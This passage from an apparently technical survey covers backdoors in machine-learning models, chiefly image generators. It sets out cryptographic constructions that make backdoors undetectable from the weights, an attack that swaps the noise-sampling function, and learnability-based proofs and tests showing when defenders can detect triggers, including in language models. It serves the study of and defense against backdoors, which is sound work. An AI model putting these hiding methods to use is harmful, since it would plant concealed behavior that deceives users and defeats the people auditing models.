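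A defender who can read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave two other constructions for simple classifiers that start from random weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, which the attacker can use to change the classifier's answers. For random Fourier features, detecting the pattern is at least as hard as Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem whose difficulty rests on that of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points). For networks with one hidden layer, the construction relies on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard, meaning that no efficient program can tell pure noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

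Later work extended these results to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but its code reveals nothing useful. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, hid them so well that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. The results where the defender sees all the weights are:

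| Work | Models | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Classifiers with random Fourier features | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Obfuscated networks and language models | Secure obfuscation exists |
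| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with noise added to some weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed, random first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard for keeping others from using it |

Each result has practical limits. Choudhary and colleagues prove that a backdoored classifier is hard to distinguish from a clean one whose weights have random noise added, but a defender with the exact original weights could compare the files and see that something had changed. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues gives the attacker pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, which is less useful than a chosen target. They also point out that the obfuscation results require even honest models to contain obfuscated programs, which real models do not.

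None of these theorems proves that an ordinary diffusion model can contain an undetectable backdoor when the defender can read its weights, but theory leaves that possibility open for the generators people download. The signature idea could work for a generator that users reach only through a website, since a program could check the prompt or the noise for a signature and return the target if it found one. The obfuscation result might in principle extend to a denoising network, but only if clean generators were obfuscated too.

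Some attack papers use "undetectable" loosely. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes its attack on diffusion models as inherently undetectable by existing defenses because it leaves the weights alone and replaces the function that draws the random noise. No scan of the weights will find this attack, but checking the installed software could reveal it, and drawing the noise with a separate trusted program could disable it. A defense paper should therefore say which parts of the system its defense covers.

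### Cases in which defense is provably possible

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker cannot plant a cryptographic backdoor merely by labeling training examples as triggered or clean. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with an equal number of labeled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. Any rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

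Kaneko tested this on four language models with 10,000 triggered examples each. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models recognized new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all the positions, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem is less reassuring for people who download image generators, because they usually have no examples of the trigger. It also doesn't apply to attackers who write a secret rule directly into the weights.

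Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who receives one input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They describe a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
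4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. If attackers could pick the trigger themselves, they could make the two cases look the same.

Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given kind can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's answers to random inputs, then checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. Since the backdoor affects so few inputs, the new function probably won't have learned it.

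For example, suppose d is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 10,000. A sample of 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including an affected one. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote. According to the proof, the final decision is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

If an efficient program can learn the functions, an efficient program can also defend them, and defense is sometimes much easier than learning. A decision tree answers a series of yes/no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Changing the answer for very few inputs requires a leaf that lies many questions deep. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, the tree has 64 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2³². Then the trigger must reach a leaf at least 16 questions deep in either the clean tree or the altered one. A random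 input reaches that depth in the clean tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can flag any input that does.

This success does not extend to all programs. If secure obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient defense works for general circuits of polynomial size, even when the trigger is chosen at random. Large neural networks are closer to such circuits than to small decision trees.

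The positive results don't cover today's image generators, because the main theorems concern 0/1 answers, the VC dimension of a large network is enormous, and real attackers choose their triggers carefully. But the learning defense suggests that a defender could train a new generator on pictures the suspect one made from ordinary noise and prompts. The new model would probably not learn a rare trigger. This would be expensive, and it could fail if the trigger were a common phrase such as "beautiful car", because some of the ordinary prompts would contain it.

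### What each claim needs

These claims run from the easiest to support to the hardest. Each one needs the evidence for the claims before it as well.

1. "It detects these attacks." The researchers show that each attack works without the defense, fix the threshold in advance, and report the TPR and FPR for each attack separately.
2. "It detects new backdoors made with these methods." Someone else trains the test models, using new triggers and targets. To put both the miss rate and the FPR below 5%, the detector has to get 59 independent backdoored models and 59 clean ones right, including clean fine-tuned models.
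3. "It works on different kinds of backdoors and generators." The test covers all five target types, several triggers and samplers, low and high poison rates, and light and heavy training. It includes at least one generator with joint attention and reports the worst group.
4. "It is practical for a public website." The researchers measure the FPR on tens of thousands of ordinary prompts, estimate how many alarms would be real, and report the added time and any loss of picture quality.
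5. "It withstood our adaptive attacks." The creators attack the exact rule that the detector uses, try several simple approaches, and show how ASR, utility and detection change together as they adjust each attack.
6. "It resists an attacker who knows the method." Independent teams get the program, the threshold and the detector's scores, along with enough computing power to train many backdoored models. They use both automated searches and their own ideas, and none finds a backdoor that evades detection while meeting the agreed limits on ASR and utility. The claim should state how much they spent, since only a proof could cover every efficient attacker.
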